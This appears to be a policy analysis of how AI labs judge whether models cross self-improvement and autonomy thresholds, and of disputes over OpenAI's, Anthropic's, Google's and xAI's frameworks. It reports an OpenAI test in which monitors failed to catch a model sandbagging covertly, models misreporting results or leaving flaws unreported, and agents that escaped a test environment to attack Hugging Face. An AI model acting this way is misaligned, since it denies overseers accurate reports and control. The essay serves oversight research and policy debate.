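| Model's failure rate | Speed-up if checking takes 1 hour | Speed-up if checking takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
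| 10% | 5× | 1.7× |
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.7× | None |

A model that fails at nearly a third of its tasks can still make researchers two and a half times as productive if its mistakes are easy to spot. That is well short of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of AI progress, which is about 5.3× in Redwood Research's model and about 40× by Anthropic's estimate. So frequent failures would limit acceleration if each one takes up the full 10 hours of the researcher's time.

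In Anthropic's examples, the failures often took much less time to fix than that. One short test answered the question about consecutive messages, and the model corrected its claim about the training run as soon as the user doubted it. If a typical failure takes 20 minutes to fix, even a high failure rate hardly slows anyone down. But some errors go unnoticed. When Mythos Preview recorded a lucky measurement as a new best, a team that believed it might have spent weeks building on an improvement that didn't exist. Anthropic could make its case much stronger by reporting how often its staff catch such errors and how much time the errors waste.

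The failure examples also add little to Anthropic's argument that staff would notice if a model were extremely strong in some area of research, since a model could be that strong and still make all of these mistakes.

### Whether better elicitation would remove the failures

A model might fail only because its developer gave it poor instructions or tools. Anthropic doubted that this explained the failures in its examples. Its models had shown the same problems for months, several full-time employees were working on them, and Anthropic did not believe that more persistent feedback or better elicitation would generally resolve them.

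That is a good argument, though a limited one. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to fix these faults, so if a better prompt were enough, its staff would probably have found it. The tutorial example also fits, because the user asked for fact-checking twice and still found errors.

But the examples also suggest that elicitation can help. In both cases above, the model reached the right answer once the user asked it to check, and asking it to "triple-check" the tutorial uncovered four more bugs. A scaffold that made the model test every factual claim before stating it might have prevented some of the errors, though it would have required more computing and time. It would not help the model judge which questions are worth asking, which Anthropic's staff also listed as a weakness.

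Training may remove the faults even where elicitation can't. Seven weeks after publishing the Mythos Preview examples, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. A finding based on such faults therefore needs to be renewed often, because faults that have lasted for months may soon disappear.

### What OpenAI decided about self-improvement

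OpenAI still relies mainly on task scores at this threshold. In September 2026 it determined that GPT-6 Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had replaced part of its earlier test suite because models were close to the top of one test and another contained problems that no one could solve under the test conditions. It used five evaluations for Astra:

| Evaluation | The model's task | How OpenAI scores it | Written assessment of Astra |
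|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share solved | 78.05%, below the cut-off for High |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness and speed | Strong |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster | Share of the original time saved | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model within five hours | Share of the gap to a professionally tuned version closed | None |
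| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank against a reference set of solutions | None |

OpenAI's written account mentions a cut-off only for the debugging evaluation. That evaluation is also the most realistic, because the bugs delayed real experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra's score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs.

It is far from obvious that this is less help than a mid-career engineer would give, which is the standard for High. An engineer who could fix about four in five of the bugs that took up hours or days of OpenAI researchers' time would be very helpful. OpenAI's point that its models still solve "only a subset" of the difficult tasks would also be true if they solved 95% of them. The account doesn't give the cut-off or explain how OpenAI chose it. For a set of virology questions, by contrast, OpenAI explains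 that its cut-off of 31% is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. A similar comparison with engineers would make the debugging result much easier to interpret.

OpenAI has better reasons for caution about the other results. The best human solution to the NanoGPT task cuts training time by 72.38%, making training about 3.6 times as fast. Even a model that beat that solution would only have shown skill at small-scale training on one chip. OpenAI notes that the task doesn't show that a model can plan and run training at the largest scale. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of High capability, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short of High. OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers, and none of the five evaluations measures that effect.

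The finding also got little attention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, lists seven points as the most important things to know about the launch, and AI self-improvement is not among them.

### Different caution for different risks

OpenAI handled doubt about biology more cautiously. Astra scored above the cut-offs on three of the four evaluations for High, two of which may have become too easy. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said laboratory studies might later change this conclusion.

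It also counted the model's refusals as correct, which gives an upper estimate of what the model knows. This moved one result above the 80% cut-off. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% as measured and 90% with refusals counted as correct.

Refusals probably matter little when a model is fixing bugs, but a model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI tested how well its monitors detect this by instructing Astra to underperform and hide it. On an internal coding benchmark, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught no cases. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

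This is not evidence that Astra held back on the self-improvement tests, since the model was following instructions and OpenAI's other tests found it better behaved than its predecessor. But the finding that Astra is below High depends partly on a score below a cut-off, and OpenAI's framework calls for a cautious upper estimate when testers can't overcome deliberate underperformance. The system card gives no such estimate for the debugging score. If Astra's real ability were a few points higher than its score, it might be above the cut-off, but readers can't check this without knowing where the cut-off is.

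### Provisional findings

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule for handling doubt. If it can't rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. It did not give Gemini 3 Pro this designation for AI research because the model's combined score was well below the alert threshold.

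Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, shows how the rule can work. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had reached its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

By contrast, OpenAI published a provisional finding about Astra's hacking ability in its August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and confirmed it in September. Before confirming the finding, the company had strengthened its security and paused internal work with the model that did not comply with the new rules. A provisional finding therefore lets a company start safeguards while testing continues, without committing it to a final answer.

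A provisional finding about AI research would probably last longer than one about hacking. Testers could check Astra's hacking ability by asking it to break into a well-protected browser, but no single demonstration would show that a model can double the pace of research. A developer might therefore be unable to rule that out for several model generations. Google's rule is useful in that situation only if the company can keep the safeguards in place for that long.

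Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with "less confidence" than before, and promised to keep monitoring the model's contributions. Because the threshold has only two outcomes, the lower confidence did not change the formal consequences. Under Google's rule, the same evidence might have led to safeguards, since the slope of Anthropic's capability index could not rule out a doubling. The decision would have depended on whether staff interviews and everyday experience were enough to rule it out.

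Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company must still say whether a model has crossed each one, but it puts more emphasis on reports about the overall risk from its models, taking safeguards into account. If strong safeguards are already in place, it may spend less effort on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

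The approach works well for Anthropic's misalignment threshold. Anthropic accepted that this threshold applied to Mythos Preview, as it did to some earlier models, and focused on how likely the model was to cause harm. It judged the risk very low, though higher than for previous models. The approach is harder to apply to automated research, where the danger is that progress becomes too fast for people to respond. Safeguards against theft or sabotage don't slow progress, so Anthropic still needs to know how much the model speeds it up.

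Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions increasingly rest on subjective judgment rather than easily interpreted results. It also discovered mistakes late in its evaluation process that could have led it to underestimate the model. Both are reasons to allow for error, which a report on overall risk can do only by stating how likely an error is and what its consequences would be.

### When a 15% chance is enough

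Suppose a developer thinks there is a 15% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it adds safeguards and the model hasn't crossed, it has wasted their cost, N. If it doesn't add them and the model has crossed, it suffers a loss, M. This is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost. With p as the chance that the model has crossed, safeguards are the better choice on average when:

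p × M > (1 − p) × N

Dividing both sides by p × N gives M / N > (1 − p) / p. With p at 0.15, that is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. If needless safeguards would cost $20 million, the developer should add them whenever a miss would cost more than about $113 million. The required ratio changes quickly with the probability:

| Chance that the model has crossed | How many times N a miss must cost |
|---|---|
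| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

Most safeguards short of a halt would easily pass this test at 15%. Under Anthropic's current policy, treating the AI research threshold as crossed would probably add little burden, because it would lead mainly to outside review of some risk reports. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a much harder case because the company would have to halt development. If a needless halt cost $1 billion a month, failing to halt when the threshold had been crossed would have to cost at least $5.7 billion a month to justify a precautionary halt. An uncontrolled acceleration of AI research could plausibly do far more damage than that, but nobody can estimate the damage with any confidence.

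If two months of testing would settle the question, a developer that makes a provisional finding risks two months of needless safeguards rather than a year or more. The ratio of 5.7 applies in each of those months, but the total burden of a false alarm is much smaller.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. The developer pays for needless safeguards, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. If the developer counted only a tenth of that harm, it would not act at 15% until the harm from a miss was about 57 times the cost of the safeguards. The officer or leadership team making the decision may try to count everyone's losses, but they work for the company that would pay for a false alarm.

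Outsiders can't tell from "cannot rule out" or "less confidence" what probability the company has in mind. Nobody can completely rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, so Google DeepMind must be using some limit that it doesn't state. A limit of 1% would imply that it considers a missed crossing about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, while a limit of 15% would imply less than six times. Developers could publish the estimated probability that each model has crossed, along with the probability at which they would add safeguards. The estimates would be rough, but readers could see whether a developer thought the threshold had probably not been crossed or was prepared to accept a substantial chance that it had.

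## Disputes over whether a threshold was crossed or moved

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had launched the model on 5 February and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that classification.

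The accusation had legal weight because California's SB 53 had taken effect in January. The law requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about whether they do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

### A clause about long-range autonomy

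The table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework has one column for the harm a model could do and another for the safeguards it needs. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires security controls, protection against misuse, and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't make any of these conditional on autonomy. But according to the harm column, a model that can get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk.

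OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this wording "ambiguous". In it, OpenAI says that it meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that it had only recently noticed the other possible reading.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. He said OpenAI seemed unwilling to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler didn't find the wording ambiguous either.

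OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards are supposed to be specific to the risk beside them, and the only misalignment risk in that row involves long-range autonomy. A separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. If every High cybersecurity model already needed such safeguards, that rule would be partly redundant.

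The critics still have the better argument about the wording. The separate rule would still matter for models that are High in biology or self-improvement, and OpenAI did write a condition into the misalignment bullet, which it limited to large-scale internal deployment. The condition that OpenAI says it intended is not what it published, though it may be sensible, because a model that can hack but can't follow a long plan is easier to contain.

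Neither side disputed whether the safeguards existed. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it checked the records after the fact and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the model needed the safeguards if it had long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability, based on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or cut-offs for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

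The card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI's best evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that tested the model on attacks that require planning over many stages under realistic constraints. The model solved none of them. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, however, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.

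The definitions make OpenAI's position harder to defend. Long-range autonomy means enough independence to carry out a High-level harm such as a cyberattack, including by deceiving people when the plan requires it. One of the two ways a model can reach High in cybersecurity is by automating whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, which does not necessarily involve deception. But OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole operations, so it is hard for the company to be confident that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

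OpenAI treated its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it took that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the model would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the clause.

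The difference may come from how much OpenAI had prepared. It had set cut-offs beforehand for three cybersecurity evaluations, and it accepted the consequence when the model passed all three. It had nothing comparable for long-range autonomy, so it relied on its own staff's judgment.

Five months later, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The attack shows that models able to hack and act independently inside an AI company were a near-term problem, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, because the agents ran on different models. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment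 in which a model uses tools.

The Midas Project's allegation has had no known public outcome under SB 53. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the case centred on the Hugging Face attack, and the complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

### Disputes over a number and over an update

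xAI had a numerical limit and still faced a dispute, although such a limit would have prevented some of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

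The defence has some basis, since MASK tests what a model tells people and a coding model mostly produces code. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. Either way, an exception for coding models is much more convincing if a company writes it into the policy before it has a coding model that fails the test.

Google's dispute was about whether its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. After the update on 12 February 2026, Deep Think scored 84.6% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on that model. The spokesperson later added that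 Google had carried out further safety evaluations before the launch.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this model before it was announced, which is plausible but unproven. Google's commitment applies whichever model Deep Think used, because a jump of 53 percentage points is a material increase. Google may have kept its commitment if it ran the further evaluations, but outsiders had only the spokesperson's statement as evidence.

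### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic has changed its rules on autonomy and AI research more often than it has argued about what they mean:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The first policy includes a threshold for autonomous replication |
| October 2024 | That threshold becomes a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but does not by itself require stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | The AI research threshold splits into two levels, the lower one for automating entry-level work |
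| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| By April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace of progress, takes the place of the entry-level standard |
| July 2026 | A clarification excludes AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere |

Critics can point out that nearly all of these changes made it harder to cross a threshold or reduced the consequences of crossing it. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic's tests stopped ruling out the entry-level standard in November 2025, and several staff initially thought Opus 4.6 was at or near it. By April, Anthropic was judging Mythos Preview against a much more demanding standard.

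The strongest evidence Gallagher cites for this view comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing some thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. He doesn't believe Anthropic's decisions under this pressure were unreasonable, but people under such pressure are poorly placed to tell whether it affected them.

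In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, later gave a similar reason for the change. He said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

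There is also a good case that the old thresholds were in the wrong places. A model's ability to copy itself is alarming, but the risk of catastrophe depends on what the copies can do and how easily people can shut them down. OpenAI has no formal threshold for self-replication either. There was also a reason to split the AI research threshold. The main danger at the lower level is sabotage by a company's own models, which calls for different protections than theft by a foreign state does.

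The entry-level standard may have been too low for the danger it was supposed to mark. METR considered the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 very low, although some of Anthropic's staff had thought the model was close to that standard. A company that halts or raises alarms when the risk is that low loses credibility it may need later.

In November 2026, seven months after rewriting the threshold, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new one on the basis of a forecast. Investors may well welcome such news, so the announcement doesn't prove candour. But it does show that the new standard was within reach, which counts against the charge that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. The change in consequences is easier to criticise. Under the original policy, a company without adequate safeguards would have had to pause. In November, crossing the threshold mainly required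 Anthropic to give outside reviewers unredacted or minimally redacted access to any risk report that it had heavily redacted for the public, and to delay development only if it was clearly ahead.

Karnofsky's account can also support the rewrite. If severe consequences pressure a company to deny that its models are dangerous, milder consequences should make its determinations more honest. But an honest determination that requires little action protects people only if someone else acts on it.

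Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by judging Mythos Preview against both the old and the new wording of the threshold. Readers could then have seen whether the change affected the result. This would have taken little extra work, since the company had already asked its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI also claimed, outside its safety framework, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by its own measurements (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. In the same month, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra was below High in AI self-improvement.

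These statements look contradictory, because the High threshold requires a model to help each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. An assistant that finishes several days' work, and that all researchers can use at once, sounds at least that useful.

The definitions measure different things, however. A system counts as an intern if it can do a certain kind of task, while High depends on how much a model helps the staff. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by Help Net Security, reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. An agent that needs a researcher's help to finish a task saves less time than the task's length suggests.

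Suppose a mid-career engineer needs three days for a typical task and so finishes between one and two a week. A system that completes two such tasks a week for each researcher does more work than the engineer. It is clearly the better assistant if the researcher needs two hours per task to explain the goal and check the result. But if this takes a full day per task, the researcher spends two days a week on it, and the system may be less helpful than an engineer who needs one meeting.

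OpenAI's two statements can both be true only if supervision takes up much of the time the system saves, or if the system can do too little of an engineer's job. OpenAI could measure both, but its determination for Astra relied on test tasks instead. Until it publishes how much time its researchers save, outsiders have good reason to ask why several days of a researcher's work count as an intern's job rather than an engineer's.

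The claim also does not imply that a model can do open-ended research, because OpenAI's definition of an intern specifies well-defined tasks and human direction. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 failed at two open-ended research projects, in both cases partly because of poor judgment. An intern in OpenAI's sense would be far from the "superhuman" scientist in its Critical threshold.

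### A correct conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was unusual because METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. But METR judged that the report did not contain enough evidence to establish this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone.

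METR filled the gap with its own tests of the model and with evidence from public use: people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use is strong, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. If Anthropic had been wrong in February, public use would have revealed the mistake only after the harm had begun.

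Anthropic also sent METR unpublished evidence: further details of how staff used the model, results from its capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this evidence made the risk look meaningfully lower. In April, Anthropic published the same kinds of evidence about Mythos Preview, but METR still thought it needed outside evidence to call the risk very low.

Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR questioned an assumption behind the whole report. Anthropic tested only for the automation of AI research and treated this as an early warning for every other field. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of models with human experts in several fields. If AI learned to automate some part of weapons research first, tests of AI research would give no warning.

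### The terms of METR's review

METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small team a non-public document. The document contained an internal review of the Risk Report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up conversations. METR also drew on an earlier review, during which Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the public version of that report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence about automated research out of the public report.

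A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, but it could also have blocked the review altogether because the process was still a pilot. METR wants to limit future checks to redactions.

A developer's veto over publication can matter even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to get it published. METR's review was still critical, and Anthropic had reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked the result, people would have noticed it was missing. This protection works only when the reviewer is well known and free to mention the work.

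METR finished two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covered Anthropic's report as it stood, and the updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted survey answer and restore the missing word "modest". As a result, only the original includes criticism of how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR lists the differences in an appendix, but someone who reads only the updated version's summary could easily conclude that Anthropic's report had been clear from the beginning.

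The review took more than seven weeks. By the time METR finished it, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review does not cover. If outside reviews are always finished after the next model is announced, they can improve a developer's methods, as this one may have, but they can't stop a mistaken determination from taking effect.

### What could settle these disputes

Outside evaluators are most useful when they examine the disputed judgment. OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to GPT-5.3-Codex: Irregular, Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. They found faults. The UK AI Security Institute took only about 10 hours to develop a general method for getting past the safeguards, and OpenAI published that result. But the four tested hacking, sabotage and safeguards, while OpenAI's own experts made the judgment about long-range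 autonomy.

Gallagher argues that outside audits are not enough if the company also writes the standard. An auditor who checks a vague policy will usually find that the company followed it. In financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a government agency oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and license private bodies to work out how to test for them. Nobody has set up such a system. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends the present approach because he thinks the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against writing test scores into law, but a weaker one against setting up a technical body that could update them.

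By December 2026, only some thresholds had criteria fixed in advance. OpenAI's cybersecurity cut-offs worked as intended in February, while long-range autonomy still had no published test. The company had promised in the GPT-5.3-Codex card to make the disputed clause more explicit. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the rewrite in August, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the year.

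Better criteria would also state what happens when a test can't rule out an ability, which models a limit covers, and when an update needs new tests. Developers could add these rules without a breakthrough in measurement. A sentence on one of these points would have resolved most of the xAI dispute, and a sentence on another would have settled the second half of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Legal duties to follow a published framework had existed in California since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act contains a similar duty, which starts on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places comparable obligations on its signatories. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving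 its AI models* describes it as a commitment to "robust internal controls".

Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 at $1 million per violation and OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so the fine alone would hardly affect a decision about a major model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law lets a company adopt almost any safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. If he is right, OpenAI could have avoided the legal dispute by rewriting one sentence of its plan before the launch.

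A binding duty can also encourage companies to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the purposes of the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk levels but ties no required safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If that is right, none of Anthropic's changes to its AI research threshold could violate the California law.

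A judge could decide whether OpenAI's clause made long-range autonomy a condition, because judges routinely interpret wording. But deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability would require experts, who would face the same lack of tests as OpenAI.

The Hugging Face case suggests another route, since California does not have to prove that a model crossed a capability threshold before arguing that OpenAI endangered and misled the public. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

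A state can also demand records that a company would not give to a voluntary reviewer. California served OpenAI with a subpoena about its security incidents in September. But Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, OpenAI had still not answered the office's detailed questions when the state sued.
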